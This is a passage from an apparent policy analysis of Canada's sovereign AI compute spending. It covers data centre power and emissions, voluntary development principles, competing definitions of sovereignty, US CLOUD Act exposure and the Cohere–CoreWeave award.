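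Household electricity bills can rise if a utility builds new power plants or lines for data centres and spreads the cost across all its customers. Provinces control most of these decisions. British Columbia and Quebec ration power to data centres, while Ontario and Alberta have proposed rules to make developers pay the full cost of their electricity.

A developer can avoid putting pressure on the grid by building its own power plant, but in Alberta that usually means burning natural gas. Developers have proposed 30 data centres in the province. *Statement from Stephen Legault*, a response from the campaign group Environmental Defence, estimates that together they could double Alberta's electricity demand and add at least 24 megatonnes of greenhouse gases a year. That assumes developers build all 30, which seems unlikely. The group also criticizes Alberta's new fee, which applies only to large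 data centres on the public grid and so gives developers another reason to build their own gas plants. This criticism is strong even if developers build far fewer than 30 data centres.

Legault also objects that some projects have skipped full environmental reviews. Wonder Valley, a proposed data centre in Alberta, avoided a full provincial assessment, and the federal government exempted two other projects from its own review. Without those reviews, residents may know less about water use, noise and emissions before a province approves construction. Data centre operators respond that they can reuse waste heat and recycle their cooling water.

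Developers often want land where First Nations have legal rights or their own systems of government. *Six reasons why Canada is emerging as a serious data centre jurisdiction*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes early, meaningful engagement in those cases as a legal requirement. ISED asks both supercomputer bidders and private developers about Indigenous participation, but its criteria do not require a First Nation's consent in either case. Participation can bring jobs or a share of ownership without giving a community the right to refuse a project.

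Solomon responded to many of the local concerns on 3 September 2026 with Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. The 23 companies that signed include Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Bell, Telus and Cohere. They agreed to create lasting local benefits, avoid shifting electricity costs to residents, limit water use and environmental harm, disclose local impacts, and bring strategic value to Canada. The government consulted Indigenous groups on the principles, but the five commitments do not include Indigenous consent.

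The principles are voluntary and contain no penalties or binding definitions, so a company could argue that almost any reduction in water use met its promise. Solomon told reporters that provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth". Saskatchewan published its own framework at about the same time, as the law firm Blakes notes in *Shaping data centre development*. The federal principles may still help local governments, because the companies promised to provide "reliable and verifiable information" about their projects. A town could use that information in deciding whether to approve a site, but it could not easily rely on the promise if a company withheld the information.

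The federal government has more influence over projects that need its money or guarantees. It could make its support conditional on the developer paying for grid upgrades or staying below a fixed limit on water use. The government already asks applicants to the supercomputer call for some of the necessary information, including proof of power supply and how many litres of water the site will draw each year. For private data centres, the government would have to put such conditions in a final financing or purchase contract, because a memorandum of understanding is not binding.

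## What makes computing sovereign, and whether the spending achieves it

The government calls the national supercomputer, the 500 megawatts promised in Budget 2026, and the providers that earn the Access Fund's highest rate "sovereign", but it does not always mean the same thing by it. A data centre can be Canadian in some respects and foreign in others, and being Canadian in each respect protects against a different risk.

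### Five meanings of the word

In the simplest sense, computing is sovereign if the machines are in Canada, where Canadian courts and police can reach them. Sovereignty can also refer to ownership, which determines who earns the profits and who can sell the business. It can refer to operation, because the company that runs the machines can also cut off a customer, or to jurisdiction, which determines which governments can compel that company to hand over data. Finally, it can refer to who supplies the chips and software, currently mostly American firms.

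An American cloud company's data centre in Quebec is Canadian only in location. Even if a provider is located, owned and operated in Canada, a US court may still be able to order it to produce data if it has a large American business. Almost every provider depends on foreign chips.

Shared Services Canada divides digital sovereignty into three branches in a briefing note described in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026). Technological sovereignty means not depending heavily on foreign-controlled vendors. Operational sovereignty concerns whether foreigners can interfere with a service, and data sovereignty means that information stays under the country's jurisdiction and control. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the Access Fund does best on technological and operational sovereignty.

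### What the two programmes require

ISED's SCIP guide sets four sovereignty requirements for the supercomputer. The first, data protection, requires bidders to safeguard sensitive data, "prioritize" keeping data in Canada, and explain how they would manage cross-border access and legal problems. This covers location and partly addresses jurisdiction.

The second requirement, infrastructure control, is that Canadian entities must own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract. The Strategy's web page describes the future machine as "Canadian-owned and located", but under the guide a university could lease it from a foreign company if the university showed that the lease met the requirements.

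A lease may work as well as ownership in normal times, but it is weaker in a crisis. If the foreign owner went bankrupt, or its government ordered it to stop serving Canada, the university might have to go to court to keep using the machine.

Under the governance requirement, Canadian institutions must decide who uses the system and for what purposes, and they need enough expertise to check what their suppliers do. ISED gives the example of access to a vendor's private code under a confidentiality agreement, so that Canadian experts can review changes to firmware, the software built into the hardware. Under the last requirement, on supply chains, bidders may use foreign-made parts, but they should use Canadian technology where possible and avoid becoming locked in to one vendor.

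ISED's wording on foreign interference is inconsistent, though the contract with the winning bidder will matter more than the wording. ISED's definition of sovereign compute calls for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party could restrict access on its own, but its instructions to bidders call for safeguards to ensure that none can. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) relies on the weaker wording and concludes that the rules allow a measured degree of foreign involvement.

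The Access Fund's test for a sovereign provider is stricter on ownership, because it requires "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority". Geist points out that ISED has not defined the standard for decision-making authority. A Canadian-owned company whose American lender could veto major decisions would be hard to classify.

| Meaning | SCIP | Access Fund's sovereign provider |
|---|---|---|
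| Location | Machine in Canada; data kept there as a priority | Machines and data in Canada |
| Ownership | Canadian ownership or control by contract | Ultimate Canadian ownership |
| Operation | Canadian institutions decide on use and access | Canadian operation and decision-making authority |
| Jurisdiction | Bidders explain how they would manage cross-border legal problems | No test of exposure to foreign courts |
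| Supply | Foreign parts allowed; Canadian ones preferred | No condition on chips or software |

Neither definition automatically applies to the private data centres that the government hopes to back. Leela Polushin, an ISED spokesperson, told McIntyre that the Access Fund's definition applies only to its subsidy, but that the principle of Canadian control is consistent across programmes. The government could therefore count a data centre towards the 500 megawatts even if its operator would not qualify as sovereign under the Access Fund.

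### Solomon's argument

Solomon's case for the spending has four premises. The first is that AI is a basic input to the economy. In an interview for BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), he called it a "general-use technology" and agreed that he saw it as foundational in the way reading and writing are. He compared public support for AI to the spending that brought broadband to rural areas. In its May 2026 release on the first Access Fund awards, the Government of Canada similarly called compute "core infrastructure for the AI economy".

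Solomon's second premise is that relying on foreign-controlled computing is dangerous. On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montreal, he presented the choice as building AI at home or having to "rent" it from neighbours, according to Reynolds (2026) in *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says*. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026 : Ottawa veut bâtir l'IA au Canada* that he also wanted Canada to keep more control over its infrastructure, computing capacity and data.

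An organization that rents computing power can lose access, face a higher price, or find that its provider has to obey a foreign government. These risks need different protections. A Canadian operator makes a sudden loss of service less likely. Competition keeps prices down, whoever owns the competing firms. Protection from foreign legal demands requires an operator that foreign courts cannot reach. Dependence on foreign chips is a slower risk, because a supplier can refuse to sell new chips but cannot easily disable those already installed.

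The third premise is that public money can reduce this reliance. When Solomon raised the Access Fund's rate for sovereign providers in November, he argued that the resulting demand would support investment in infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada". His argument is more plausible for existing providers than for large new data centres.

The hardest premise to establish is that the gain is worth the cost. Solomon's comparison with broadband supports spending on access, but access does not require Canadian ownership, since a start-up can train the same model on an American company's machines in Quebec. If a Canadian provider costs more, the extra money buys industrial growth and protection against a cut-off of service. Whether that protection is worth the price depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do, and both are very uncertain.

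Solomon's approach to sovereignty includes working with allies. His October 2026 event at the London think tank Chatham House was titled *Sovereignty is not solitude*. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he had showcased Canada's alliance with Germany at ALL IN. Canada has since joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

If Canada rented computing from several allies, it would still depend on foreign suppliers, but several governments would have to act to cut it off, and Canadian buyers would have more choice on price. The arrangement would do less for privacy, since a Canadian hospital that sent patient records to Germany would expose them to German legal demands.

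### What American authorities can demand

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, is the foreign law that worries Canadian critics most. American authorities can use it to compel a company under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody or control", wherever the data is stored. The law firm Osler notes that the act also covers non-American companies that operate in the United States.

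US investigators who want records that an American cloud company stores in Toronto can obtain a warrant and serve it on the company in the United States. If the company controls the records, it has to produce them or challenge the demand in court, even if a Canadian subsidiary holds them. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* concludes that keeping data in Canada is therefore not enough to protect it.

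Osler argues that the Act gave US law enforcement no new authority to obtain data, but clarified how traditional rules apply to cloud companies. A provider can ask a court to consider a conflict with another country's law. BLG (2026), another law firm, advises organisations to collect less data, encrypt or anonymise it, and destroy it when they no longer need it. Encryption protects stored files well if only the customer holds the key, but it helps less with AI because the provider's machines usually need readable data to train or run a model.

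Canadian-owned companies can also be subject to the Act. Geist explains that this depends on whether a company has enough links to the United States for a court there to issue a binding order, and whether it controls the records. *Special Report Canadian Data* (2026) identifies Rogers, Telus and BCE, which owns Bell, as companies whose American connections expose them to the Act. Telus is the first developer the government chose to work with on a large data centre. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, has conceded that a Canadian supplier "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts".

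Geist (2025) describes the resulting dilemma in *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*. Small Canadian providers may have too few American links for a US court to reach them, but they lack the money and security expertise to build a strong alternative. The large telecommunications companies have those resources but are exposed to US courts. This problem matters most for the Access Fund's current call, which is for health and life sciences companies. Some of them are likely to handle patient records, and the 80% rate will not guarantee that those records are beyond the reach of US courts.

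It is less clear how much this should worry Canadians. Mondaq's *Data sovereignty looking to the past* argues that there is little or no evidence of foreign access to government or business data in Canada, and questions whether a strategy built around data sovereignty is warranted. American courts can sometimes bar a provider from telling its customer about a demand for data, so the public record may be incomplete. Even so, the lack of known cases is a good reason to reserve the most expensive protection for the most sensitive data.

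Canada also makes similar demands. In 2025 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police sought data held by OVHcloud, a French provider, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company had a presence in Canada.

Geist would rather change the law than rely on data centres. Canada could impose serious penalties on companies that hand over data in breach of Canadian law, which might persuade a US court to narrow its order for the data. Such a law would cost far less than a data centre and would protect data held by companies of any nationality. But it might not work, since the US court would still decide, and it could hurt Canada's trade. In April 2026 Geist wrote that the United States was also using trade policy to press countries that try to move data beyond its reach.

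### The Cohere award

The Compute Challenge's first deal shows how widely the meanings of sovereignty can differ. On 6 December 2024, the day after the Strategy's launch, then finance minister Chrystia Freeland announced up to $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models for businesses. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), she described the funding as the first use of the Challenge's $700 million. The government finalised the award on 20 March 2025.

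Cohere was to put the money towards a $725 million project to buy computing at a new data centre, so the public share of the project is at most about a third. CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, builds and operates the centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is the anchor tenant, and other companies can buy capacity there. The government expected the centre to open in 2025.

The funding agreement runs until April 2049. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists it as "partially conditionally repayable", so the government may recover part of the money under conditions that the entry does not specify. The project's title also mentions a workforce of annotators, people who label and check the material used to train models.

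The data centre clearly meets only one of the five meanings, location. CoreWeave, the company that operates it, is American and within reach of US courts. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the centre would use the latest chips from Nvidia, also an American company, according to The Logic's *Cohere to build multibillion dollar AI data centre in Canada*. A start-up that bought computing from CoreWeave there today could claim at most the Access Fund's lower rate.

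Some Canadian data-centre operators objected that the programme was helping to pay for a project by an American rival, CoreWeave (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan*). Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst replied that the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior government official said that Cohere had chosen the operator, that no other Canadian AI company was large enough on its own to justify new infrastructure, and that the deal was a chance to attract foreign investment.

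Gomez argued that the project would help Canada keep its talent and intellectual property, and would meet the data-sovereignty needs of heavily regulated industries. The second claim is too strong for customers worried about US law, because CoreWeave is subject to it. In its *Strategic Response Fund* statement, ISED expects the project to reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure", which is true only if "foreign" refers to where the machines are. Cohere had been training its models on American infrastructure from companies such as Google. It can now do some of that work in Canada, but it still depends on an American operator.

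A better defence is that Cohere owns the models it trains in Cambridge and could copy a finished model to another data centre if CoreWeave became unreliable. Canada would then keep a valuable asset even if it lost access to the building. That is a reason to help Cohere grow, but it would apply equally if Cohere had rented the machines in Ohio. The case for paying to have them in Ontario depends on whether CoreWeave would have built there without the subsidy, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

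The official told Hemmadi that the award was likely a one-off in size and structure, and that later money would probably go to projects in which Canadian firms supply the computing. By the end of November 2026, the government also planned to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere itself, McIntyre reported, more than six times the compute award.

Cohere's $240 million is about 34% of the Compute Challenge's budget. It is the only award that the web page *Canadian sovereign AI* links to the Challenge, and it is uncertain whether the government has committed any of the other $460 million. This is hard to check because the public database lists the Cohere agreement under the Strategic Innovation Fund, an older programme for industry, and does not mention the Compute Challenge.

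### Who should get the money, and what it can buy

Canadian technology companies want public money to go to domestic suppliers. Before Budget 2025, the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for growing technology firms, asked the government to build sovereign AI and cloud infrastructure and hire Canadian firms to do it, as BetaKit reported. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank the council created, has since welcomed the Access Fund's ownership test. It wants similar criteria for federal contracts so that public money does not end up with foreign firms.

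The consultancy Deloitte replies that favouring Canadian companies and protecting sovereignty are separate goals, and that combining them obscures the choices involved. The distinction is useful because buying from a Canadian provider can keep profits and skills in the country, which may justify a higher price, but does not necessarily protect data from foreign courts. A government that mainly wanted that protection would look at a supplier's American links before looking at who owns it.

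Other critics consider the label "sovereign" misleading as long as the chips are American. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* calls total independence an illusion that Canada cannot afford, and recommends "managed dependency", in which the country uses its energy, minerals and control of data as leverage. Geist agrees that reliance on foreign chips, software and models is largely unavoidable.

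John Weigelt of Microsoft and Michael Pelosi of Cohere gave the usual reply in September 2026, that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control and need not build everything (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). Both companies benefit from a definition that allows foreign parts, but their point is sound. A Canadian university that owns a machine full of Nvidia chips can keep running it through a trade dispute, at least until it needs spare parts or replacements, while a university renting the same chips from an American cloud company could lose access at once. The label "sovereign" is misleading only if the government uses it to suggest that Canada no longer depends on foreign chips.

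Critics also doubt the return on the money. In Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, a sceptic named Harrison argues that companies hoping for subsidies and contracts have driven much of the debate. He adds that the federal sums are too small even as seed capital for large-scale AI infrastructure, and cites an $85 billion funding round by the American developer Anthropic, which was more than 40 times the Strategy's original $2 billion. Geist objects that companies collect public money for investments they would have made anyway.

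Harrison's comparison rules out matching the largest American developers. It is less relevant to a university laboratory or a company with 50 employees, which needs a tiny fraction of that computing power and may get none without help. Geist's complaint is harder to answer. The government could address it by asking private developers to show what they would not build without public support, and by publishing the evidence after it signs a deal.

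Environmental groups question whether the data centres should be built at all, and a sovereign data centre uses as much power and water as any other. In its assessment of the Cohere project, ISED acknowledged that the project might indirectly increase greenhouse gas emissions, depending on where the electricity comes from. The federal principles on responsible development partly address these concerns, but they are voluntary.

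Electricity also limits what Ottawa can promise. Policy Options (2026), a public-affairs magazine, argues that the federal government cannot announce data centres "and expect power to appear", because provinces run the electricity system. It proposes agreements in which Ottawa offers capital and long-term public-sector demand in return for provincial commitments on power. These agreements could also limit emissions and what households pay, which would protect residents more firmly than the voluntary principles do.
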